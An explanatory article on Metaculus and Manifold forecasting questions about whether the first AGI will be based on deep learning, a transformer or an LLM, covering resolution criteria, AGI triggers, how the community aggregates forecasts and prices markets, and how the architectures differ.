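# Forecasting Questions on Whether the First AGI Will Use Deep Learning, Transformers or a New Method

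## What is a forecasting question about the first AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do a very wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people. People disagree about the exact threshold, so anyone forecasting AGI's arrival has to choose one. A first-AGI question is a forecasting question about a property of the first system to meet such a threshold.

Some of these questions are about ownership. On a question list from Metaculus, a forecasting website, in a copy from October 2026, forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation, and 11% that it will be part of a government project. Other questions are about how the machine will work. Since 2016, users of Metaculus, and later of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, have put probabilities on whether the first AGI will use deep learning, whether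 it will be a transformer or a large language model, and whether a copied human brain will get there first. (On the same Metaculus list, mind uploading had a 0.5% chance of arriving before AGI.)

The resolution criteria of such a question are the written rules for declaring it yes, no or void. Their two most important parts are the description of the property and the AGI trigger, which is the test or linked question whose resolution determines which system is judged.

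### How the two sites arrive at a number

Forecasters on Metaculus enter a probability, revise it when they like, and receive a score once the answer is known. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that they buy no shares and stake no money. The figure at the top of a question page is the community prediction, which combines users' individual forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, it is a median of each person's latest forecast, excluding bots, with newer forecasts weighted more than older ones. The weighting favors recent forecasts so strongly that, on a question with 1,900 forecasters, only about 44 of them (the square root) have to predict or update to shift the figure substantially.

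A community prediction can move when someone withdraws, even if none of the remaining forecasters has changed their mind. In the Metaculus FAQ's example, Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%. Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically to clear out stale opinions, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. That works well for a question that runs for a year, but one of the AGI questions below is due to close in 2199, so a forecast on it could stand for nearly 18 years before being withdrawn.

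For a question about when an event will happen, each forecaster draws a probability curve over possible dates. The median date is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened, according to the combined curve.

Metaculus administrators and moderators resolve its questions. Only the resolution criteria are binding, and the background text is there for context. They can end a question without an answer in two ways. They mark it "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus names a person or group, called a Resolution Council, to decide the outcome.

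Manifold users start with 1,000 units of a play currency called mana, which they can't convert to cash, and spend it on YES or NO shares. A share on the correct side pays one mana when the market resolves, and a share on the wrong side pays nothing. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely would therefore expect to gain 0.10 mana by buying a YES share for 0.50. Buying YES shares raises their price and selling them lowers it, and the site displays the current price as a probability. According to Manifold's *FAQ*, the site matches each trade first against limit orders, which are standing offers from other users at a fixed price, and then against an automated market maker, a program that trades from a pool of mana set aside for that market. If the pool is small, one large bet can move the price a long way.

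The two numbers are different kinds of aggregate. Metaculus counts each forecaster once and adjusts only for how recent the forecast is. Manifold gives traders more influence the more mana they bet, which gives confident traders more weight and also introduces some biases specific to market prices.

The bigger difference is who resolves the question. On Manifold, the market's creator does, and is free to use their own judgment. Moderators rarely step in. Manifold tells them to correct a blatant misresolution but to leave a resolution alone if it is "defensible, even if poorly". If the creator is inactive and the criteria are hard to interpret, three moderators must all agree on an interpretation. Otherwise, they resolve the market N/A, which cancels it and returns the traders' mana. A creator can easily lose interest in the site before an AGI market resolves. Traders in such a market are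 therefore forecasting both the technology and how the market's creator, or three moderators, will judge it years from now.

### Deep learning, transformers and their rivals

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the network's output is useless at first. Training compares the output with the correct one, calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. Programmers don't write the rules that the finished network follows, as they did for older AI built on hand-written logic. The term "deep learning" doesn't specify how the layers are connected.

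A network's architecture is its wiring, and the older choice for text was the recurrent network. It reads a sequence one item at a time, and at each step it updates a running state that roughly summarizes everything so far. This is efficient, but early material tends to fade as later material overwrites it. Training is also slow, because the network cannot work on the 500th word before it has finished the 499th.

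*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network that doesn't use recurrence. A transformer relates the parts of its input mainly through self-attention, an operation in which each position in a sequence takes a weighted mix of information from other positions. In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy, not the suitcase. The position holding "it" can draw heavily on the position holding "trophy", however many words lie between them, and the network calculates how heavily from the content of the words. This process repeats through dozens of layers, each of which also has a small network that processes every position separately.

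A transformer can train on a whole passage at once because it doesn't have to finish processing one position before starting the next. This suits modern chips very well. The drawback is that doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires, because each position can use information from every other.

State-space models are designed to avoid the growing amount of computation that attention needs as a text gets longer. Like a recurrent network, a state-space model carries past information in a fixed-size running state, so each new word takes the same amount of computation however long the text already is. Unlike most older recurrent networks, it updates the state by a rule simple enough for the chip to process a long sequence in parallel during training. The best-known example is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Their main change was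 to make the update depend on the current input, so that the network can learn what to keep and what to forget. A fixed-size state still cannot hold a long document word for word, whereas attention gives the network direct access to earlier words. Many designers therefore combine the two kinds of layer, and these hybrids make questions about transformers hard to resolve.

A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network trained first to predict text, and usually trained further. The term does not specify the network's architecture. Most LLMs are transformers, but Gu and Dao trained language models that use the Mamba architecture instead, and many transformers process images or proteins and are not language models.

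### Why the probabilities have to nest

Transformers are one type of deep-learning system, so if two questions use the same AGI trigger, the probability of "transformer" cannot exceed the probability of "deep learning". Someone who gives deep learning 90%, and thinks a deep-learning AGI would be a transformer two times in three, should give the transformer 60%. The remaining 30 points belong to other deep-learning systems, such as state-space models or designs nobody has published yet. LLMs are also deep-learning systems, but they only partly overlap with transformers, so logic alone cannot determine which of those two should have the higher probability.

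Traders can profit when market prices break this rule. Suppose Manifold priced "transformer" at 70% and "deep learning" at 60%, with both markets resolving on the same trigger. A trader could buy a YES share in deep learning for 0.60 mana and a NO share in transformer for 0.30, a total of 0.90. If the first AGI is a transformer, the YES share pays one mana. If it does not use deep learning, the NO share pays one mana. If it uses deep learning but is not a transformer, both pay. The trader makes a profit in every case, as long as the markets' creators resolve them correctly. These trades also raise the deep-learning price and lower the transformer price, pushing the two back towards a consistent order.

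Metaculus has no such mechanism between separate questions. Different people answer them at different times, and the site combines the forecasts for each question independently. A transformer forecast could be higher than a deep-learning forecast simply because different people answered the two questions, or because the questions had different triggers, so it would not prove that any single forecaster was confused.

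### The AGI trigger

Metaculus has two much-cited sets of criteria for general AI, each attached to a question about when it will arrive. One question is about when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive. The other, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, has stricter criteria. Both require a single system to pass four tests.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
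|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd problems (sentences like the one about the trophy) | 90% average accuracy on a question set covering many academic subjects |
| Mathematics or code | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten such exams in the training data | 90% on interview-level programming problems, with one answer per problem |
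| Games or robotics | All 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from human-readable instructions |
| Latest median | 3 September 2027 (copy of October 2026) | 15 April 2030 (early December 2026) |

The weaker test consists of tasks that looked hard for AI around 2020. The Decoder, a technology news site, described them as tasks that a typical college graduate can easily perform, though this overstates the average graduate's skill at one of them, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stricter test, which Metaculus opened on 23 August 2020, also requires the system to handle physical objects. In its Turing test, the judges try to identify the machine by asking difficult questions designed to favor the human participants.

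In the October list, the median for the stricter test was 8 November 2030, more than three years after the median for the weaker one. The spread around each is wide, with the middle half of forecasters' probability running from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weaker test and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the stricter.

Manifold's market of the same title copies the stricter question and includes its detailed conditions in the description. The system must be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on a knowledge question or report its progress while it builds the car. A set of specialized programs cobbled together does not count, so some designs are ineligible whether or not they are transformers. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration of all four abilities, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system has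 them, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks. A developer's statement may therefore be enough, and the clause does not require the developer to describe the design.

Even this one test exists in two versions. The Manifold copy requires an average accuracy of 90% on the knowledge questions and at least 75% in every subject. The text stored in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, dated March 2026, no longer includes the 75% minimum. A system that averages 92% but scores 70% in one subject would pass under the newer wording but fail under the older one.

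The gap between the weaker and the stricter test is much larger, and it can change the answer about architecture. Suppose that in late 2027 a transformer passes the weaker test by chatting convincingly, doing the SAT and clearing the video game, but it cannot put together a model car. In 2030 another company's system, which uses state-space layers and no attention, passes the stricter test. The first AGI was then a transformer under the weaker test but not under the stricter one, even though nobody disputes how either machine works. Under both tests, it was a deep-learning system.

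Some people doubt that passing even the stricter test would show that a system is AGI. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* worries that a rigid model, unable to create novel capabilities for itself, might still pass. The market resolves YES if the creator finds it absurd to call the winning system AGI, and NO if the creator is comfortable with the name. As a rough guide, the creator will ask whether some fundamental limitation stops the system from doing things like running a company or developing new medicines, or whether it only lacks scale and resources. The price was 76% in a copy from April 2026, but traders had bet very little mana, so it may reflect only a few people's opinions. If they are right, the system that resolves the Metaculus question will not be the first one this creator would call AGI, and the two may well have different architectures.

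## What does the Metaculus question about deep learning ask?

Metaculus users were forecasting the route to human-level AI well before anyone on the site asked about deep learning. The question "Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?" opened on 6 November 2016, the year the economist Robin Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated people, or "ems". To emulate a brain, engineers would record its structure in fine detail and simulate it on a computer, so that the simulation thinks as the person did. They could copy an intelligence this way without understanding how it works. Estimates of the computing power required differ by many orders of magnitude, depending on how much detail the simulation has to include.

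The answer to Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI* is yes if someone creates a viable emulated human ("functioning, lasting, sane, etc.") before another form of human-level digital intelligence exists. The emulation has to directly simulate the connectome, the brain's network of neural connections. The other intelligence has to equal or surpass "most or all core human cognitive capabilities", but the criteria don't specify a test or a judge to decide whether it does. A program that reasons better than nearly everyone but cannot learn a new job over several months might qualify under "most" but not under "all".

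The question resolves as Ambiguous if neither kind of machine has arrived before 1 January 2060. Before an edit on 20 October 2018, it would have resolved negatively in that case. The edit changed the probability that a forecaster should give. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that at least one of the machines arrives in time, and a 5% chance that, if so, an emulation comes first. Under the old rule, they should have forecast 3%, which is 5% of 60%. Under the new rule, they should forecast 5%, because cases in which neither machine arrives no longer count.

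Any first AGI other than an emulation counts as a "no" on this question, whether it is a neural network or a program of hand-written logic. A forecaster could be sure that the first AGI won't be an emulation and still have no idea what method it will use.

### Barnett's question and its likely trigger

Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* opened on 7 June 2020. It closes on 30 December 2099 and should resolve two days later. By October 2024, 267 people had made a forecast. Barnett also has a bet with Robin Hanson on whether ems (brain emulations) will come before AGI designed from scratch, and Metaculus users can forecast the winner in Barnett's *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*.

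Archived copies of the question page include its title, dates, topic tags and forecasts but omit the background text and resolution criteria. It is therefore unconfirmed how Barnett defined deep learning, what event would count as the arrival of AGI, and who would judge the outcome.

Metaculus's stricter AGI question, the one with the model car, opened eleven weeks after Barnett's, so Barnett cannot have linked to it at the start. The most likely original trigger is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), which had been open since 18 January. An earlier version of its text used the four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence", though the word "weakly" now in the title makes it sound less like an AGI question. Barnett or a moderator could also have switched to the stricter test later.

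If Anthony's question is the trigger, its tests favor some ways of building an AI over others. The text in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) lets developers train on other mathematics problems freely, but the cap on SAT exams in the training data is a problem for large language models. Companies usually train these models on much of the public web, where practice exams are easy to find. A model could answer every question correctly and still break this rule, unless its developers had filtered the exams out. A network trained only to predict text also cannot learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the images on the screen. The first system to pass may therefore be one that somebody adapted for these tests, and the most capable AI at the time might never qualify.

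The relevant date is when the system and its abilities are first described publicly, for example in a paper or press release. Disputes are settled by the same kind of three-person vote as in the stricter question, but the vote would determine only which system passed the four tests. Someone, presumably a Metaculus administrator, would still have to decide whether that system was "based on" deep learning.

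A forecast's meaning also depends on how the deep-learning question resolves if there is no AGI by 2100. If it resolves no, a yes resolution requires both that AGI arrives in time and that it uses deep learning, so a forecaster's probability of yes cannot sensibly be higher than their probability of either. The community prediction of 95% in October 2024 would then imply at least 95% confidence in AGI this century. If the question instead becomes void, as the brain-emulation question does, a forecaster can say 95% while thinking that AGI this century is unlikely.

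### Why the answer was in doubt in 2020

Ten days before Barnett's question opened, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Most of the earlier evidence for deep learning came from narrower successes, such as recognizing images, translating text and playing Go. Few people had been able to try a single network on a wide range of tasks.

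Many researchers also thought that human-level AI was decades away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts from 296 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences. Those the survey team first contacted in 2019 gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Deep learning had dominated AI research for less than a decade, and forty years was ample time for another method to replace it. But opinion was already changing quickly. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and by 2019 that date had moved up to 2034.

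Surveys of this kind collect dates and probabilities but not the reasons behind them. In 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each about the limitations of deep learning. Cremer wanted to learn their reasons and deliberately did not ask for numbers. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The other ten were philosophers, cognitive psychologists, mathematicians, computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Cremer considered the term AGI too ambiguous and asked instead about a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work.

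All 25 thought deep learning was useful. They disagreed about how many obstacles stood between it and human-level intelligence, and how hard they were. The optimists pointed to how much progress had come from adding data and computing power, and thought new skills such as reasoning and planning might emerge from adding more of both. They found it plausible that researchers had already made all the fundamental discoveries. One expected "business as usual", with some good ideas and much more computation. The pessimists thought essential insights were missing, and often argued from what they knew of animal intelligence. One of them called the belief that progress would continue "blind faith unsupported by facts". The pessimists also considered scaling up deep learning without new algorithms infeasible or inefficient, because it needed disproportionately more data for each new feature.

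The experts named 40 limitations in total, but Cremer had asked them what deep learning would never be able to do and whether they saw limitations that others missed, so even an optimist would have had something to add. The list also mixes very different kinds of limitation, from how easily an attacker can fool a network to the network's lack of conscious perception. Cremer kept each expert's own terms, so some entries may describe the same problem in different words. At least one entry, constructing sentences according to grammatical rules, was soon out of date because language models could do it with little trouble.

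Cremer then looked for issues that optimists and pessimists both used to support opposite conclusions, and found five:

- **Abstraction:** whether neural networks already form abstract concepts effectively. A network with an abstract concept of a container, for example, could apply it to a cup, a suitcase or a harbor.
- **Generalization:** whether a network's success on examples it has not seen before is a reason for optimism. The optimists were often impressed by it, but test examples usually resemble the training data, so the same result can also look like weak evidence.
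- **Explanatory models:** whether deep learning can produce compact models of what causes what, and whether an intelligent system needs them.
- **Planning:** whether training in a sufficiently complex environment is enough for a network to learn to plan far ahead and break a goal into smaller ones.
- **Intervention:** whether a system has to learn by acting on a complex, real environment and seeing what happens, and whether deep learning can support this.

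The interviews are better evidence of which arguments experts found credible than of how many experts held each view. Cremer chose the sample for variety, found most of the interviewees in a few English and Californian cities, and did all the interviewing and coding alone. The interviews still show that in early 2020 well-informed people looking at the same networks disagreed about whether deep learning had a future.

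### Why a broad category makes a yes easier

A pessimist in Cremer's sample could still have answered yes to Barnett's question. The missing insight might be a better kind of memory, or a training method that needs far less data. If engineers build it into a many-layered network and set the weights by training, the result is still deep learning. The transformer was a new idea of this kind in 2017.

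The title of Barnett's question sets no limit on new insights, so a forecaster can doubt that the methods of 2020 will lead to AGI and still expect it to use deep learning. For example, a forecaster might give a 25% chance that those methods will lead to AGI with more data and computing power, a 55% chance that AGI will need major new ideas within deep learning, and a 20% chance that it will come from something else. This forecaster should put 80% on deep learning. Metaculus separated the two issues in its 2022 *AI Progress Essay Contest*. One suggested topic was whether deep learning is sufficient for AI that would transform society as much as agriculture did, and, if not, how many "new substantial insights" it might need.

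Forecasters can also get the details wrong and still be right about a broad category. One of Cremer's optimists predicted that incremental progress would lead to superintelligence, and gave the example of training a network on the code that programmers share on GitHub. Companies later trained very capable systems on such code, but they mostly used transformers, while the expert had imagined "convolutional attention mechanisms". That difference doesn't matter for a question about deep learning, though it could decide one about a particular architecture.

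What counts as deep learning may also change. Cremer defined it as the end-to-end training of many-layered networks through differentiable computations, which make it possible to calculate how a small change in any weight would change the network's error. A strict reading might exclude a system whose developers trained its parts separately or wrote some of them by hand. But the interviewees disagreed significantly about what the term meant, and Cremer expected its meaning to change as the field did. If people keep applying the term to whatever neural networks become, that alone makes a yes more likely.

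The words "based on" are also open to interpretation, because a system can use a technique heavily but owe most of its intelligence to something else. *Where is the AGI Roadmap?*, an entry in the 2022 contest published by Metaculus, predicts that the first AGI will "extensively use machine learning", and adds in a footnote that this is distinct from the Metaculus question about what AGI will be based on.

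The loosest reading would count any system that contains some deep learning, which would make it hard for the question to resolve as no. *For the Record* (2023) illustrates the difficulty. It predicts that the first superintelligence will not use deep learning as a component at all, and accepts that a few neural layers for processing images would prove it wrong. Even a team that wrote the reasoning part by hand would probably use a deep network to process the images in the weaker AGI test.

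If "based on" means that deep learning is the system's main method, it is easier to imagine the question resolving no. The first AGI could be an emulated brain, whose connections come from a scan rather than from training. It could also be a program built on logic, or one that learns by some method without layered networks. In a copy of the Metaculus forecasts from November 2025, emulation had a 1% chance of coming first. Deep learning had 95%, which leaves about four percentage points for everything else if the two questions would judge the same system.

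## How do questions about transformers and language models define a yes?

A question about transformers must specify how far a network may depart from the 2017 design and still count, whereas a question about deep learning can leave the architecture open. In Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the Metaculus question about deep learning, lists the parts a network must have and the changes its designers may make. The answer to Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* depends on which kind of layer does most of one particular job. Isaac King's Manifold question, *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, is about whether language models could reach AGI, rather than whether they will be the first to do so.

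| | Barnett's market | The transformer market | King's market |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI trigger | A "robotic AGI", as another Manifold question defines it | The model that resolves a linked market on AGI's arrival, probably one about a long Turing test | None, and no fixed test for AGI |
| Property | Transformer-like architecture "at its core" | Attention does more than half of the mixing between tokens | Some architecture is unambiguously both an LLM and an AGI, within a limit on computing power |
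| Judge | Barnett, relying on credible reports or academic publications | The creator, with the developers' own label as the default in unclear cases | King, once there is broad consensus, with a user vote on disputed terms |
| Deadline | 1 January 2100 | 2049 | Closes in 2100, but has to wait for consensus |
| If no AGI arrives in time | No | N/A | Not stated |
| Price | 31% (7 February 2026) | 44% (23 February 2026) | 74% (7 June 2025) |

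### A list of required parts

Google researchers designed the 2017 transformer for translation, with an encoder to read the original sentence and a decoder to write the translation. Later designers often kept only one half, such as the decoder in GPT models or the encoder in BERT, a Google model for analyzing text. Barnett accepts either half or both, but the network must have multi-head self-attention (several attention operations side by side in each layer), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately, and positional encoding, which adds information about where each word stands in the sequence. Researchers have trained decoders without positional encoding that people in the field call transformers, but a literal reading of the last requirement would exclude them.

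The list of permitted changes is much longer. Designers can replace self-attention with a close approximation, such as sparse attention, in which each position draws on only some of the others. They can add an external memory, state layers or recurrent connections. They can also use convolutions, which combine each position with its near neighbors, and mix whole convolutional or recurrent layers with the self-attention. Barnett also permits new activation functions, kinds of normalization and training algorithms, though a training algorithm isn't part of an architecture.

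Any combination of these changes is acceptable, with no minimum share for attention. A fifty-layer network with five self-attention layers and forty-five recurrent ones has all the required parts, and the list explicitly allows recurrent layers alongside self-attention, which points to a yes. But variations must also "retain the core functionality" of the transformer, and a skeptic could argue that a network with so few self-attention layers does not.

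Around 2023, a trader on Manifold raised a different problem by pointing out that a transformer can be one piece of a larger system, which may have "no meaningful 'core'". A household robot might use a transformer to interpret instructions, a second network to control its hands, and a search program to choose between plans. It would need all three to cook dinner. Barnett's criteria also use the phrase "main cognitive component", which probably rules out the network that controls the hands but does not help to choose between the transformer and the search program. Nobody had replied to the trader by February 2026.

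Larger systems of this kind are especially likely here because the AGI has to be robotic. Barnett leaves the definition of robotic AGI to a linked question and adds that the winner must be a "unified single AI system". That phrase closely resembles the wording of Manifold's copy of the stricter Metaculus test, so the linked question probably requires something like assembling the model car. In that test, a robot whose different parts work closely together can still count as "unified".

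Barnett's market resolves no if nobody has produced strong evidence of a transformer-like robotic AGI by 1 January 2100. A yes therefore requires that robotic AGI arrives in time, that it is transformer-like, and that credible sources confirm this. A trader who gives 90% to the first condition, 50% to the second if the first is met, and 70% to the third if both are met would price a yes at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 31%. That was the market price in February 2026, when the market had eight traders. Those traders may think a transformer is as likely as not and still have good reason to bet no.

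### Which layers do most of the mixing

The creator of the transformer market avoids a list of parts and asks how information gets from one place in the text to another. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A network qualifies as a transformer if attention layers do the majority of its "inter-token information mixing", the process by which different parts of the input influence each other. It does not qualify if it relies mainly on recurrence, convolution or state-space operations such as those in Mamba. A hybrid qualifies only if attention accounts for more than half of the mixing, "measured by parameter count in the relevant layers". (The parameters are mostly the network's weights.)

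The words "relevant layers" matter because attention has a minority of the weights in most transformers. In the original design, if each token is represented by *d* numbers, the self-attention in a layer has about 4*d*² weights and the feed-forward network has about 8*d*², so attention has about a third of the layer's weights. If the rule compared attention with the whole network, the 2017 transformer wouldn't count as a transformer. But the feed-forward network doesn't mix information between tokens, so the creator would presumably leave it out, and attention would then account for all of the mixing.

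Anyone with the design can count parameters, but the count is an imperfect measure of how much information passes between tokens. Attention needs more computation as a text gets longer, while its number of parameters stays the same. If a hybrid had 40% of its mixing parameters in attention, the market would resolve no, even though attention could do most of the computing on a long document.

The line between attention and its rivals is also less clear than the rule implies. Both this market and Barnett's accept linear attention, a cheaper variant. Ordinary self-attention finds the weights for its mix by comparing the current token with each earlier one. Linear attention simplifies the comparison so that the weighted sum can be rearranged. If *q* is a list of numbers representing what the current token needs, and *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ represent what earlier token *i* offers and contains, the output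 is, apart from some scaling:

Σ (*q* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ = (Σ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ) *q*

The sum in brackets on the right doesn't involve *q*, so the network can store it as a table of fixed size and add one term for each new token without revisiting earlier ones. This table is a running state, like the one in a recurrent network or a state-space model. The market counts linear attention as attention but excludes Mamba and RWKV, a recurrent design that grew out of work on more efficient attention. If a new design fell between the two groups, a judge might have to classify it largely by its name.

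If public information doesn't settle the matter, a model counts as a transformer if its developers describe it as one, and doesn't if they market it as "post-transformer" or as an alternative. A company could therefore change the result by changing its advertising. Real hybrids and secret designs raise further problems, which a later section covers. If the AGI consists of several models, the question's creator consults credible technical sources and considers the model responsible for most of the system's "reasoning and planning capabilities". This is more specific than Barnett's "core" but still requires judgment.

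Other Manifold markets have looser criteria for a yes. One possible answer to *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible to everyone?* is "Transformer based or mix of Transformer and other architectures", which stood at 75% in December 2024. Any mix counts, so the fifty-layer network with five attention layers would easily qualify.

Manifold's *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?* has graded answers instead of a single cutoff. In May 2026, when only nine people had traded, the market gave 7% to transformers being the best design to scale up, 50% to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 5% to a large model of some other type, such as Mamba, and 38% to the need for a "paradigm shift". The exact definition of a transformer matters most for modified transformers, which had half of the probability.

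### Which system counts as the first AGI

The transformer market is about whichever model causes a linked AGI market to resolve. If the AGI market "resolves to 2049 because of no AGI by then", the transformer market resolves N/A. Its traders can therefore ignore futures without AGI, unlike traders in Barnett's market. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between 44% and 31%.

The clause about 2049 fits Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year in which an AI will first be able to pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test. Its traders understand 2049 to mean 2049 or later. The criteria are officially a draft, and small changes to them could decide which model counts as the first AGI. In an experiment reported in 2025, people chatted for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and usually took the AI for the human. Traders thought five minutes was too short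 to count. If it had been enough, the first AGI would have been a GPT model, and GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer".

There may never be a winning model to examine. *AGI When?* refers to a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about whether a computer will pass a Turing test by 2029. One trader thought such markets would most likely resolve because one of the men conceded, without any test. The AGI market could then resolve to a year, but the transformer market's creator might still not know which model to judge.

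A market's criteria for AGI can also change while people are betting on it. In 2025, a user who had created a series of AGI markets deleted their account. Someone then asked the traders in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* whether it should copy *AGI When?*, which uses a Turing test. That November, a moderator tied another market in the series, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, to Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, which focuses on whether employers would choose an AI over a human remote worker. The 2028 market will resolve no if that market's answer is no, but a yes will only prompt further review. The original description had mentioned neither Turing tests nor remote workers.

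### What an LLM could do, and what comes first

King's market resolves yes if an architecture exists that is "unambiguously" both an LLM and an AGI, and if the world's computers on the day the market opened would have been enough to train and run it. The first AGI does not have to be an LLM.

A method may be able to reach AGI without being the first to do so. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in a biplane. Three weeks later, the British airship R34 completed a crossing too. An airship could make the crossing, but anyone who had bet that one would be first lost. In the same way, a new design might reach AGI in 2029 even if LLMs would have reached it in 2032. Money and habit also affect which method comes first. Companies have spent years adapting their chips and software to transformers, so a transformer could be first even if a neglected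 design would have worked better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance that the first AGI will be an LLM, a 30% chance that something else will come first although an LLM could have reached AGI, and a 25% chance that LLMs can't reach it. This forecaster should put 75% on LLMs being capable of AGI, the sum of the first two chances. The probability that LLMs are capable should normally be at least as high as the probability that an LLM comes first. King's rules allow exceptions because the first AGI might be an LLM that needs more computing power than the limit allows, or a system that people hesitate to call an LLM.

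News about AI can also affect the two numbers differently. In November 2024, a trader in King's Manifold market quoted a Reuters report in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the results of scaling up pre-training, the first stage of an LLM's training, had plateaued. Another trader replied that pre-training had plateaued, not LLMs. A plateau might lead companies to switch to another design, which would make an LLM less likely to be the first AGI. It is much weaker evidence that no LLM could ever reach AGI, since developers can improve a model in later stages of training.

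The limit on computing power is generous. The market was open by February 2024, when no company was using more than a small part of the world's computers to train one model. The limit also applies to speed, not total computation, so a training run could in principle last for decades. But King requires the finished system to be "usefully intelligent", and says that one needing 1,000 years to answer a question would not count. For comparison, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* excludes any AI that is both slower than a human and more expensive to use.

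King edited the description to rule out a loophole that a trader called Mira had suggested. Mira proposed running a transformer in a loop on its own output, with weights chosen so that it runs every possible computer program. It would do one step of the first program, then one step each of the first two, then one step each of the first three, and so on, a method called dovetailing. If any program is an AGI, the transformer would eventually be running it. King objected that the overall system would hardly be an LLM and would be too slow. Mira answered that it would be a single model with frozen weights, and King replied that this wasn't the intended meaning.

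The word "exists" is still ambiguous. One trader said that if it means "exists in principle", the answer is obviously yes, because all the world's computing power, perfectly directed at language modeling, could produce AGI. The question is more interesting if it means that someone has actually built such a model, but the trader found the wording too unclear and left the market. Another trader asked whether the model could have any training data at all, including data that nobody has. The description doesn't settle that either.

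The word "unambiguously" may exclude many of the systems people are most likely to build. A trader asked whether AutoGPT as a whole would count as an LLM if scaling up the LLM inside it produced an AGI. In AutoGPT, hand-written code manages the memory and a fixed set of states, while the LLM makes the plans and chooses the next state. Nobody had replied in the thread by June 2025. The creator of *Will tweaking current Large Language Models*, a Manifold market on whether modified LLMs will lead to AGI, accepts such additions as long as the core is an LLM, but King's wording seems stricter.

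In September 2026 the consultancy Forrester declared that OpenAI's Astra met its definition of AGI. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Astra only just passed the self-learning requirement, and to do so it needed a special harness from OpenAI, software around the model that managed its memory. Someone who agreed with Forrester would still have to decide whether the AGI was the language model alone or the model and harness together.

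One consultancy's opinion is not the "broad consensus" that King requires. If people disagree about what counts as an LLM or an AGI, King will defer to a vote among Manifold users. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* resolves entirely by a yearly poll, on the grounds that nobody knows which definition people will eventually settle on.

### Can King's market ever resolve no?

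Around May 2024, a trader complained that King's market "would probably never resolve to no". Six months later, another wrote that it "effectively cannot resolve to no" and would resolve yes as soon as AGI existed, whether that took 5 years or 50. The second trader later said this was about the logic of the wording, not about LLMs.

A no is much harder to establish than a yes. One working example is enough for a yes, but for a no, people have to agree that no LLM could be an AGI within the limit, including LLMs that nobody has designed yet. Even if every attempt has failed by 2060, a better training method might still succeed in 2061 on the same computers. The arrival of some other kind of AGI wouldn't establish a no either, just as Alcock and Brown's flight across the Atlantic in an aeroplane didn't show that airships couldn't cross it.

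For the same reason, the market shouldn't automatically resolve to yes when AGI arrives. If the first AGI is clearly not an LLM, the market should stay open. One trader replied that it shouldn't resolve until people know the AGI's architecture. This trader doubted that OpenAI's new agents were purely LLMs and argued that an LLM might be only one important part of them, as a motor is in a car. Another trader, who was betting on yes, agreed that resolution would be delayed, because the first lab to build a broadly general model probably wouldn't publish its design. This trader argued for yes because current LLMs take a constant time to produce each token, so they are unlikely to be too slow, and because they can learn to use tools and to search for programs that solve unfamiliar problems.

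A no is still possible, because King asks for consensus, not proof. Engineers agree that no chemical rocket could take people to the nearest star within a lifetime. They haven't tried every design, but they know how much energy the fuel contains. Similarly, a good theory of intelligence might show that any LLM would need more computing power than King allows. According to the description, the wait will be long, probably until people have "a much better conceptual understanding of what intelligence is".

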